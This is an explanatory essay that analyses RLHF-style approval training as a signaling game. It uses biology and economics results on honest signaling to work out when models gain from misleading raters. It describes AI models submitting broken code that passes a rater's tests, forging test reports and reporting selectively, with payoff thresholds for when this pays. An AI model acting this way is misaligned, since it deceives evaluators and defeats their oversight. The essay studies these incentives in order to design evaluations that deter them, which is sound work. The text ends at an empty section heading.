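# When training on human approval makes deceptive answers pay: an analysis with signaling games

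## Approval training seen as a signaling game

Approval training means training an AI model to produce outputs that people, or a predictor of their judgments, rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A signaling game is a mathematical model of communication between a party that knows something and a party that does not. Biologists and economists use such games to work out when messages stay honest and when they mislead. The games apply to approval training because raters often cannot see everything that makes an answer right or wrong, and the reward depends on what they believe about it.

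Suppose a company is training a language model to write programs, and the model fails to solve a task. It can output a statement that it found no solution, or it can output broken code that looks right. A rater then judges the result. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. In one example, a wrong program from the model after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests for the problem. The wrong program from the model before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, yet wrong programs from that model often failed the rater's first test.

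In that experiment the model always had to submit a program. Suppose it could also admit failure, with invented rewards of 1 for approval, 0 for rejection, and 0.2 for an admission because raters value candor a little. If the rater catches six broken programs in ten, broken code gets an average reward of 0.4, twice the reward for admitting failure.

### How approval training works

Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons, in which the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people are asked to compare answers because writing an ideal one is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety there may be no single correct answer.

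From the comparisons the developers train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual method assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made, whether or not the chosen answers were true. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model that best predicts their choices will score the confident wrong answer higher.

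In the last step, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty depends only on the size of the drift, so it restrains both honest improvement and exploitation.

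Wen and colleagues separate three things that this procedure can easily conflate: whether an answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and the training reward that imitates the rating. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. Correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts, so it predicted them less well than the reward did. "Evaluation error" here means the gap between the reward an answer receives and the reward a fully informed evaluator would give it.

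RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use in domains where they can check answers automatically. Automatic checks reduce the opportunity for persuasion but do not always eliminate it. For example, if the reward depends on passing two simple tests, a broken program can still earn it.

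### The game and its stable outcomes

In the simplest signaling game, as described in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014), a sender learns a fact about the world and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the fact, and chooses an action. The payoffs depend on the fact, the action and sometimes the signal. Each part of this game has a counterpart in approval training.

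| Part of the game | In the coding case |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether the program works |
| Sender | The model |
| Message | The program and its explanation, or an admission of failure |
| Receiver | The rater, or a reward model standing in for the rater |
| Action | The rating |
| Sender's payoff | The training reward |
| Receiver's payoff | The value of an accurate rating, less the effort of checking |

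Approval training does not match a signaling game exactly. For instance, a reward model with fixed parameters has no payoff of its own. But the match is close enough to compare incentives, and it extends to models that carry out long tasks as agents. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes a formal setting in which the agent observes the full state at every step, while the human evaluator judges after observing only part of what happened. The hidden state is then the whole course of the agent's work.

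The outcome depends heavily on whether sender and receiver want the same thing. In a Lewis signaling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, they do, because both gain when the receiver's action fits the state. With two states and two signals, there are two perfect codes, and they work equally well. Communication can still fail. Huttegger and colleagues report that when one state is more common, receivers in some populations end up always choosing the action that suits that state. A rater who approves every program because most of them work would be doing something similar.

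When the model's and the rater's interests conflict, the behavior that can last is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose that the model produces a working program on 70% of tasks, and that the rater cannot check anything and approves any program that is more likely to work than not. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because if the model admitted every failure, the rater would trust every program, and the model could gain approval by handing in broken code instead. It is an equilibrium for the model to hand in code every time and for the rater to approve all of it, because the rater remains 70% confident that each program works and neither side can gain by changing.

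This second pattern is a pooling equilibrium, in which the sender sends the same message in every state, so the message carries no information. In a separating equilibrium, the sender sends a different message in each state, so the receiver learns the truth. Separation can survive a conflict of interest, for example when a false message carries a sufficiently larger penalty for the sender than a true one.

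Animals do not calculate best responses, so biologists needed a further idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, which a rare alternative cannot displace once it is common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) illustrates it with the Hawk–Dove game. Suppose two animals compete for a resource worth 2, and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by 4. Two Hawks fight and average −1 each, two Doves share and get 1 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. If nearly all the animals play one strategy, a rare animal playing the other does better. The stable strategy is to play Hawk half the time, which makes the average payoff 0.5 for both Hawk and Dove. A stable outcome can therefore include a fixed amount of aggression, and much the same can be true of bluffing.

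Replicator dynamics describes whether and how a population reaches such a point. A strategy's share grows when its payoff exceeds the average, and it grows faster when the gap is larger. In each round, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff. If one failed task in ten produces broken code at the start, the earlier payoffs of 0.4 for broken code and 0.2 for an admission give an average of 0.22. The share of broken code then rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64% over the first four rounds. It keeps rising toward 100% because the rater in this example never becomes more careful.

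### Lying, deception and misleading outputs

In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020), the economist Joel Sobel distinguishes lying from deceiving, though everyday language uses the two words almost interchangeably. He defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning is false given what the sender knows, whether or not anyone believes it.

A message is deceptive when the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver with a more accurate belief. More exactly, the belief after the deceptive message must be a weighted average of the belief the other message would have produced and a belief that gives the true state zero probability. Suppose the task has failed, and the rater would put the chance of a working program at 70% after seeing code and at zero after an admission of failure. The belief after seeing code then gives 30% weight to the belief after an admission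 and 70% weight to false certainty that the program works, so handing in the code is deceptive.

A message is damaging when another available message would have led the receiver to an action that served the receiver better. The deception does damage if the rater approves the broken program, but not if the rater rejects it anyway.

Lying and deception can each occur without the other. Sobel gives the example of reference letters that overstate a candidate's ability. If every reader discounts the praise correctly, the letters contain lies but do not deceive. A model can also deceive without lying, for example by truthfully reporting two passed tests and leaving out a third that failed.

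In the analysis that follows, a misleading output is one that makes the evaluator's belief about that particular answer more favorable than the facts warrant. The term covers false statements, selective true ones, and code whose layout hides a fault. Unlike Sobel's definition, this one does not require a comparison with other messages, and it includes errors that the model had no way to detect. It also does not imply that the model intended to mislead.

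Deception can be defined without intention. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that the traditional philosophical definition, which requires a deceiver who intends to cause a false belief, excludes much of the animal kingdom. Fireflies and butterflies, for example, evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending to. Sobel informally describes deception as deliberate, but his formal definition compares only the beliefs that different messages would produce.

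A simple learning model shows how reward can have the same effect within a single sender. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) models the sender as a set of urns, one for each state of the world, with a different kind of ball for each message. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the matching message, and reward makes that draw more likely in future. In an urn labeled "task failed", each draw of "broken code" would add 0.4 on average to the weight of that message, against 0.2 for each draw of "admit failure". Over many draws, "broken code" comes to dominate, even though the urn contains no model of the rater and no aim. Reinforcement learning on a language model is far more complicated, but it also strengthens whatever scored well, regardless of why. A capable model might also represent the rater's beliefs and plan around them, but the incentive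 does not depend on its doing so.

Martínez's *Deception as Cooperation* gives a fair reason to object to using the word "deception" this broadly. It shows that functional theories of deception, including that of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, classify some perfectly cooperative signaling as manipulative. "Misleading output" is therefore best read as describing an effect on belief, without implying exploitation.

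### Does an expected bluff still deceive?

A rater who has seen many broken programs will expect more of them, so a bluff may not mislead someone who has already allowed for it. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on sender–receiver games, illustrates the problem with an imaginary species of firefly. A firefly enters an area that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then predators evolve the same flash, and in time the fireflies adapt to it. A flash now means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator is present, its flash therefore raises the firefly's estimate of that danger from 1/6 to 1/3, which is closer to the truth.

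Fallis and Lewis at first accepted that such a signal does not mislead. In a later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offered a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead its target. The essay favors an answer from Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who derive a signal's meaning from the situations where sender and receiver share an interest. On that view, the flash means "mate", and the predator's use of it is false no matter how well the prey have adapted.

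A reader's comment below the essay makes a simpler point that applies well to approval training. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 70 end with a working program, 20 with an admission of failure, and 10 with broken code. A rater who knows these figures and sees a program will correctly put the chance that it works at 70 in 80, or 87.5%. Before seeing anything, the rater would have said 70%, so for the ten broken programs the rater's belief has moved away from the truth. Seeing a program raises the rater's estimate of the chance of a bluff from 10% to 12.5%, but lowers the estimate of the chance of any failure, admitted or hidden, from 30% to 12.5%. The rating depends on the second estimate.

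If the model never admitted failure, its message would leave the rater's estimate at 70%. Under Sobel's definition, the broken programs still count as deceptive if the rater would have believed an admission. If the rater would have ignored an admission too, no message could have changed the rater's belief, so there is no deception under his definition.

So an evaluator can be right on average and still be wrong about a particular answer. Training rewards each answer individually, so expecting bluffs does not by itself remove the incentive to bluff. It does lower the evaluator's confidence in honest answers, since the 70 working programs now get 87.5% confidence where they deserved 100%. Messages can remain useful even when bluffs are common. *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015) presents games in which deceptive signals are arbitrarily frequent and information still gets through.

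### When the misleading answer earns more

Whatever name one prefers for the bluff, its payoff turns on three quantities. One is the gain from a false favorable belief, G, meaning the reward for an undetected failure minus the reward for an admission. Another is the chance of detection, D. It is the product of the audit rate (the share of answers that the evaluator checks) and the detection probability (the chance that a check of a false answer exposes it). If the rater checks three programs in four and a check exposes 80% of faults, D is 60%. The last quantity is the loss from exposure, L, meaning the reward for an admission minus the reward for a failure that the rater catches. The misleading answer earns more on average when

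D < G / (G + L)

With the invented numbers from the coding case, G is 0.8 and L is 0.2, so broken code has a higher expected reward than an admission unless the rater catches at least 80% of it. A rater who catches 60% could remove this advantage by lowering the reward for exposed failures from 0 to −1, which brings the threshold down to 40%, or by raising the reward for admissions from 0.2 to 0.5, which brings it down to 50%. If an admission gets the same reward as an exposed failure, L is zero, and broken code has the advantage unless detection is certain. This is the case for the two-test reward in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, because anything that fails the tests gets no reward, and an honest admission would have failed them.

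## When honest signals are stable: results from biology and economics

The threshold G / (G + L) is useful only if somebody checks at least some of the answers. Economists have also studied what happens when nobody can check and every message is free to send, which they call cheap talk. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, a sender knows a number and a receiver chooses an action. Both want the action to rise with the number, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

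Suppose an answer's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The rater wants to give a rating equal to the quality, the sender wants a rating 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual rating and the one it wants. If the rater believed exact reports, the sender would add 0.1 to each of them, so exact reports cannot last. A cruder code can last, in which the sender says "low" for any quality below 0.3 and "high" for any quality above it, and the rater responds with the average of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. At a quality of exactly 0.3, the sender wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. The sender does better with "low" below that quality and with "high" above it, so neither side gains by changing.

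In this example, a code with N grades can be stable only if 2N(N − 1) times the gap in preferences is less than 1. A gap of 0.1 allows up to two grades, and a gap of 0.01 allows up to seven. At 0.25 or more, messages carry no information.

In approval training, the interests of the model and the rater are even further apart, because the reward rises with the rating regardless of the answer's quality. Costless messages that nobody checks therefore carry no information, as in the pooling equilibrium described earlier, so honesty has to depend on some kind of cost.

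### Signals that cost something to send

In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, education is an honest signal of ability because it costs able workers less. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. A year of education costs an able worker 0.5 and anyone else 1, and it teaches nothing useful. If employers pay 2 to workers with a year and a half of education and 1 to the rest, an able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1, while another worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain. Only able workers study, so employers can identify them by their education. Able workers can still end up worse off than if nobody studied. If half of all workers are able, competing employers would pay everyone 1.5 when nobody studies, whereas an able worker who studies keeps only 1.25.

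Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals, the handicap principle. He argued that a peacock's train reliably signals quality because only a strong male can carry such a burden. According to *The Handicap Principle*, a critical history of the idea, he later applied it to human language, art, and communication between the cells of one body. Many biologists remained unconvinced until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to confirm the principle.

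*A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) sets out Grafen's main example. A male's fitness is his mating success multiplied by his chance of survival, and his chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his advertising. Suppose that doubling advertising from 1 to 2 raises mating success from 1 to 1.5. For a male of quality 0.8, survival falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but fitness rises from 0.8 to 0.96. For a male of quality 0.4, survival falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and fitness falls from 0.4 to 0.24. The extra advertising benefits only the higher-quality male, so females can rely on it as a sign of quality.

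### The Sir Philip Sidney game

John Maynard Smith's 1991 version of the problem is simple enough to solve by hand. He named it after a sixteenth-century statesman who, wounded in battle, gave his water to a comrade in greater need. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith said that the story at first looks absurd in evolutionary terms, because the donor must get something out of giving. His solution, borrowed from the biologist William Hamilton, was to make the two players relatives, so that each has a stake in the other's survival.

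One player, the donor, holds a resource that guarantees survival. The other, the signaler, is either needy or healthy, and only the signaler knows which. It can send a signal of need or stay silent, and then the donor decides whether to give. The game has five main quantities:

- a is the needy signaler's loss if it goes without the resource, so its fitness falls from 1 to 1 − a.
- b is the healthy signaler's loss if it goes without, and is smaller than a.
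- c is the cost of sending the signal.
- d is the donor's loss from giving the resource away.
- k is the weight each player gives to the other's fitness, which is 0.5 for full siblings.

Suppose the donor gives only in response to a signal. A needy signaler that signals gets 1 − c for itself, plus k(1 − d) through its relative. If it stays silent, it gets 1 − a plus k. Signaling is at least as good when a ≥ c + kd. A healthy signaler gets the same 1 − c + k(1 − d) from a false signal, but 1 − b + k from silence, so it has no reason to lie when c + kd ≥ b. Full honesty therefore requires

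a ≥ c + kd ≥ b

The donor must also gain from following the signal. It gains by giving to a needy relative when ka ≥ d and by refusing a healthy one when d ≥ kb, so both conditions hold when a ≥ d/k ≥ b.

Kane and Zollman (2015) point out in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* that the players' interests conflict only when b > kd, because otherwise a healthy signaler would not want the resource at the donor's expense. If a = 0.8, b = 0.3, d = 0.2 and k = 0.5, then kd is 0.1, so healthy signalers would lie if signaling were free. Full honesty then requires a signal cost between 0.2 and 0.7. Below 0.2, partly honest hybrid equilibria can still survive.

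Honest signaling can leave both players worse off than no signaling, even at the lowest cost that keeps signals honest. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, compared honest signaling with an equilibrium in which nobody signals and the donor follows a fixed rule. If half of all signalers are needy in the example above, a donor without information does best by always giving. The average payoffs, counting each player's stake in the other, are then 1.4 for the signaler and 1.3 for the donor. With honest signals at a cost of 0.2, they fall to 1.2 and 1.275. In a version where need is continuous and uniformly distributed, Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both players lose from honest signaling whenever k is below about 0.82, which includes full siblings. This happens because the cost must be high enough to deter every possible liar, however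 rare, while the value of the information depends on how common each state is.

The condition also reveals a problem for approval training. In Maynard Smith's game, a single signaling penalty can separate the two states because the needy signaler values the resource more. But in the coding example, the model gains 0.8 more from approval than from admitting failure whether or not its program works, so a and b are both 0.8. The reward also gives no weight to the rater's interests, so k is zero. Any penalty that is the same for working and broken programs, such as one for length, either leaves broken programs worth submitting or makes working ones not worth submitting, so the penalty has to depend on whether the program works.

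### Honest messages can be free

Maynard Smith's game assumes that true and false signals cost the same. Without that assumption, the condition splits in two. The cost of a true signal plus kd must be at most a, and the cost of a false signal plus kd must be at least b. With the same numbers, the true signal can be free as long as the false one costs 0.2. No signaler incurs that 0.2 in equilibrium, because none lies. The signaler's average rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and the donor's from 1.275 to 1.325, so the donor now does better than it would by always giving.

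Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, proved that honest signaling can be stable even when honest signals cost little or nothing. In their simplest example, a signal costs nothing up to the sender's true quality and is lethal above it, so everyone signals truthfully at no cost. They then showed that the cost can also rise smoothly, as long as it rises quickly enough around the truth to cancel the gain from a slight exaggeration. The honest signal itself can still cost almost nothing.

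Lachmann and colleagues contrast the peacock with the house sparrow, whose black bib advertises fighting ability. A large bib has a low growth cost, but other sparrows can test it by starting a fight, and they attack weak birds with large bibs. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before she mates, so any deterrent to exaggeration must come from the cost of growing the train. The researchers predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals otherwise.

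Receivers who punish dishonest signals sometimes punish honest ones by mistake. If sparrows often misread bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights too. Receivers also tend to punish only lies that hurt them. A buyer whose car gets 20 miles per gallon will be angry with a dealer who promised 30, but probably not with one who promised 10. Similarly, a rater who penalizes overstated results but ignores understated ones discourages only overstatement.

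Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, went further and derived all the cost functions that support honesty in a broad class of games. A simple case shows how the derivation works. Suppose a sender of quality q gains one unit of fitness for each unit of resource z, and the receiver wants to give exactly q. Add to the sender's payoff the function

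T = D − (z − q) − ε(z − q)²

where ε is any positive number. The second term cancels the gain from asking for more, and the third makes any departure from q a loss. The sender's total is then q + D − ε(z − q)², which is highest at z = q whatever the value of D. But D is what the sender pays or receives for an honest signal. It can be negative (a cost), zero, or positive (a benefit), and honesty is equally stable in each case. When costs multiply benefits instead of adding to them, the terms of the formula are no longer separate, but Számadó and colleagues show that free and beneficial honest signals remain possible.

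Grafen reached a different conclusion because he assumed that cost always rises with the strength of the signal, and that the weakest males do not signal and bear no cost. Under these assumptions, every stronger signal must be costly. Researchers therefore cannot test what keeps a signal honest by measuring the costs that honest senders bear. They have to alter signals and observe what happens to the senders that now exaggerate.

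### The dispute over costly signaling

In their 2025 paper, Számadó, Zachar and Penn develop this result into signaling trade-off theory. In a trade-off, one quantity cannot rise without another falling, as when more display means less chance of survival. They argue that honesty requires different senders to face different trade-offs, so that high-quality senders gain more from the same investment. If all senders face the same trade-off, the theory predicts that they will all send the same signal. For example, an edible butterfly can copy a toxic one if the wing pattern is no harder for it to produce. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports a laboratory game with people in which honesty also depended on these differences and not on the price of honest signals.

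Defenders of costly signaling theory reply that it already allows for this. Biernaskie and colleagues (2014), quoted by Számadó and colleagues, wrote that the theory's fundamental element is the potential cost of faking a signal, and that it therefore covers honest signals that cost almost nothing. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, argues that the theory also covers signals kept honest by punishment. Two influential surveys had excluded these signals, partly because honest senders bear little cost and partly because punishment itself needs an explanation, but Fraser rejects both reasons.

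The defenders also have a point that the relation between cost and quality is often fixed in nature. A nestling's begging may attract predators no matter how hungry the nestling is, and Lachmann and colleagues accept that honest begging would then be costly. The measurements are less favorable to the handicap principle. Kane and Zollman cite several studies that failed to find the large costs it predicts, though other studies have found them. Számadó and colleagues cite evidence that peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones.

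Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to call the theory. Both sides now accept that honesty depends on how much a signaler would gain from a false signal relative to what it would lose, and approval training requires the same comparison. Zahavi's stronger claim, that honest signals must be wasteful, fails mathematically. Evaluators therefore have no reason to impose a burden on honest answers for its own sake.

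### Lying costs and inflated language

Economists have studied intermediate cases, where people can lie but have some reason not to. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, names three such reasons: random checks with penalties, as in tax audits; the effort of falsifying evidence, as when a manager manipulates accounts; and a dislike of lying. In his model, the deterrent grows faster and faster as the claim moves away from the truth.

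Senders usually exaggerate, but raters are not fooled. Suppose an answer's quality is a number on a scale with no upper limit, and the sender gains 1 for each point of rating but loses x²/4 for exaggerating by x points. The marginal penalty, x/2, reaches 1 when x is 2, so the sender always claims two points too many. The rater learns this and subtracts two. The sender claims 8 for an answer worth 6 and gets a 6, the answer's true quality, but still loses 1 to the penalty. It would do worse by being honest, because a claim of 6 would get a 4, losing 2 in rating to avoid a penalty of 1.

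When the scale of possible claims has an upper limit, senders with the highest types run out of room to exaggerate. Kartik shows that some of them then make the same top claims, however strong the lying cost. A stronger cost shrinks this group and brings claims closer to the truth, while a very weak one leaves a large group and extreme exaggeration. Brokerage analysts similarly tend to inflate their recommendations for companies that their own firms have underwritten.

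The rater in this example knows exactly how much to subtract. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani (2007) studied receivers who may be credulous and take claims literally. If three raters in ten are credulous, they give the answer an 8, the rest give it a 6, and the average rises from 6 to 6.6. When a sender wants to be overrated only slightly, credulous receivers can restrain it, because a large exaggeration would make them overrate it by more than it wants. They don't restrain a sender that always gains from a higher rating. In approval training, then, credulity increases the gain from a misleading answer without adding any disadvantage.

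### Penalizing the lie or the false belief

A lying cost depends on the distance between the words and the truth. An organization could instead penalize the distance between the truth and what the receiver ends up believing. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) models both penalties together. The sender has information about the state of the world but must report it in an imperfect language, so a literally accurate report still contains some error. For example, a program can pass every test on an official list that leaves out something users need.

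The sender's payoff rises with the receiver's belief. It falls when the report departs from the literally accurate one (the lying cost) and when the report moves the receiver's belief away from the sender's own best estimate (the deception cost). The table applies the model's equations to a case in which the sender knows the state exactly, and the state and the language error each have a variance of 1. The last column gives the share of the receiver's initial uncertainty that remains after the report.

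| Lying cost | Deception cost | Average exaggeration | Uncertainty remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 38% |

Without a deception cost, raising the lying cost reduces exaggeration but does not make reports more informative, because the sender passes on all of the language's error. A deception cost gives the sender a reason to correct for that error, which makes reports more informative. It also increases exaggeration, because the receiver responds more strongly to each report, but the receiver can predict the average exaggeration and subtract it. When there is already a deception cost, raising the lying cost pulls reports back toward the literal standard and makes them less informative.

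The penalty for lying must stay above zero, because at zero nothing ties the words to the facts and the game becomes cheap talk again. As the penalty approaches zero, reports become fully informative, but exaggeration and the sender's losses grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that, when the penalties for lying and deception are separate, combining a very high penalty for deception with some tolerance for literal untruths achieves nearly full information with the smallest losses. If the penalties can interact, so that a statement is penalized more when it is both untrue and misleading, the sender's losses can shrink almost to nothing.

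These results assume that receivers know the sender's incentives and discount correctly for them, and that reports and beliefs change linearly. Raters may not know a model's incentives or discount correctly for them. The distinction between lying costs and deception costs is still useful for approval training. A grader that compares each sentence of a model's report with a log of its work imposes a lying cost, but a truthful statement that all the tests passed would not incur that cost, even if the tests covered very little. To impose a deception cost, developers would have to compare the rater's verdict with that of a better-informed evaluator and lower the reward when the rater's verdict was too favorable.

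### What could make a false answer cost more

A language model needs about as much computation to generate a false sentence as a true one of the same length. Lachmann and colleagues make a similar observation about human speech and show why penalizing individual words would not help. If people asked for food by naming an item and a number, a penalty on the word "two" large enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two would be too large for someone who needs two apples. Similarly, a penalty on the word "certainly" would fall on correct answers as well as wrong ones. The penalty has to depend on the whole claim and on whether it is true.

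Checks followed by penalties can do this, provided that they catch false answers much more often than they wrongly reject true ones. Let D again be the chance that the rater catches a broken program, and let F be the chance that the rater wrongly rejects a working one. Submitting working programs and admitting failures are both worthwhile when

F ≤ G / (G + L) ≤ D

This has the same form as Maynard Smith's condition, with the error rates of the check in place of the loss from sending the signal. In the earlier coding example, lowering the reward for rejection from 0 to −1 allowed a rater who catches 60% of broken programs to deter them. But the harsher penalty also applies when the rater wrongly rejects honest work. If this happens to one working program in ten, the average loss on working programs doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

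Honest signals can also be stable when evidence is hard to fake. Economists have modeled the extreme case, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik traces this model to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. If the best senders prove their quality, the receiver infers that anyone who stays silent is not among the best. The next best then gain by offering proof too, and this continues down the scale until the receiver can infer that anyone still silent is among the worst. Formal proofs that a computer can check come close to this extreme case in mathematics and parts of programming, as long as the formal statement matches what the evaluator wants to know.

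Most evidence is less secure, and effort does not deter a model as it might deter a manager manipulating accounts. Unless the reward function penalizes computation, the extra length of a forgery does not lower the model's reward. Difficulty matters only because failed attempts receive less reward. Suppose a forged test report fools the rater one time in ten and gets no reward otherwise. Its average reward is 0.1, half the reward for an admission. If the model improves until three forgeries in ten succeed, the average rises to 0.3, which is more than an admission receives, even though the rater has not changed.

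## Why populations often settle on partial honesty

An honest equilibrium is stable once nearly everyone is honest, but a population that starts elsewhere may never reach it. Researchers call the set of starting points that lead to an outcome its basin of attraction. If honesty has a small basin, few populations will become honest through learning or evolution.

Spence's education game shows how this happens. As before, half of all workers are able, and a year and a half of education costs an able worker 0.75. Suppose each worker either never studies or studies only if able, while each employer either pays everyone 1.5 or pays 2 to educated workers and 1 to the rest. An able worker gains from studying only if more than 75% of employers reward it. *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling* (Wagner, 2013) assumes that employers want pay to match ability, so rewarding education is worthwhile only if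 more than half of workers follow the study-if-able rule. If both shares start below these levels, they fall until nobody studies and every employer ignores education.

*Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* (Jäger, 2008) shows that, under replicator dynamics, some starting points lead to codes that convey less than they could, even when sender and receiver have the same interests.

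Whether an informative equilibrium exists at all depends on how far the players' interests agree. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated random games with three states and messages that did not themselves affect payoffs, 1,500 for each level of agreement between the players' preferences. The share of games with at least one equilibrium in which receivers used the information in messages rose steadily with agreement. A few games had such an equilibrium even though the players ranked the actions in opposite orders in every state. The published examples depend on a sender whose favorite action changes with the state, whereas approval training rewards approval in every state. In some of them, one player could switch to an uninformative strategy without lowering its payoff, so the communication would be easy to lose.

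### How the hybrid equilibrium works

When sending a signal lowers the sender's payoff too little to keep everyone honest, a population can still settle into partial honesty, called a hybrid equilibrium. Wagner found one in the education game, and Simon Huttegger and Kevin Zollman found one in the Sir Philip Sidney game. Kane and Zollman treat the signaler in that game as a child and the donor as its parent. In the hybrid equilibrium, all needy children and some healthy ones signal, and parents give to only some of the children that signal.

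Suppose a needy child loses a = 0.9 without the resource, a healthy child loses b = 0.6, and the parent loses d = 0.4 by giving it. Parent and child each weight the other's fitness by k = 0.5, and four children in ten are needy. Full honesty would require a signal cost of at least b − kd = 0.4, but the signal cost is only c = 0.1.

If parents answered every signal, every healthy child would gain by bluffing. The signal would then carry no information, and a parent who knows only that 40% of children are needy would do better to keep the resource, because giving it would lose the parent 0.4 and gain only 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.36. But if parents never gave, signals would be a waste, and bluffing would decline. Once most signals came from needy children, parents would gain by answering them again.

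At the equilibrium, neither side gains by changing. Let x be the chance that a child that signals is needy. A parent is indifferent between giving and keeping when

d = k[xa + (1 − x)b], or x = (d − kb) / (k(a − b))

Here x is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. Among 100 children, all 40 needy ones signal, so 20 of the 60 healthy ones, or a third, must be bluffing.

Now let q be the chance that a parent answers a signal. A successful bluff is worth b − kd to a healthy child, so the child is indifferent between bluffing and silence when

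q(b − kd) = c, or q = c / (b − kd)

This gives 0.1/0.4, so parents answer one signal in four. A needy child gains more from the resource, so it always signals. Of the 60 signals, parents answer 15 on average, 10 from needy children and 5 from healthy ones. The signals are partly informative, because a signal raises the chance that the child is needy from 40% to 67% and silence lowers it to zero.

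The equilibrium exists when parents would give the resource to a child they knew was needy but not to one they knew was healthy (a ≥ d/k ≥ b), when signaling harms the child too little to sustain full honesty (c < b − kd), and when parents without information would keep the resource.

In the partly honest equilibrium, the share of healthy children that bluff, x, depends on the parent's cost of giving and its stake in the child's losses, but not on the signal cost. If the signal cost doubles to 0.2, parents answer half of all signals instead of a quarter, but a third of healthy children still bluff. Full honesty becomes stable only when the signal cost reaches 0.4. By contrast, raising the parent's cost of giving from 0.4 to 0.42 halves the share of healthy children that bluff to a sixth, because parents then need 80% of signals to be genuine before they will answer.

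The table gives the average payoffs in this example, counting each player's stake in the other.

| Outcome | Child | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody signals and parents keep the resource | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Hybrid equilibrium, signal cost 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Full honesty, signal cost 0.4 | 0.90 | 1.08 |

Parents do best when nobody signals. In the hybrid equilibrium, they do equally well whether they answer a signal or ignore it, so they gain nothing from the information. Signaling also lowers the child's payoff, which lowers the parents' payoff because they have a stake in the child.

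Under replicator dynamics, populations near the hybrid equilibrium circle it without settling. Wagner found that they do settle under best-response dynamics, in which a few individuals at a time switch to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria* (Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton, 2024) simulated individual animals with the random noise of real evolution. The simulated populations moved toward hybrid equilibria but often swung widely around them, so a single measurement could show much more or much less bluffing than the equations predict.

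### How often honesty evolves in simulations

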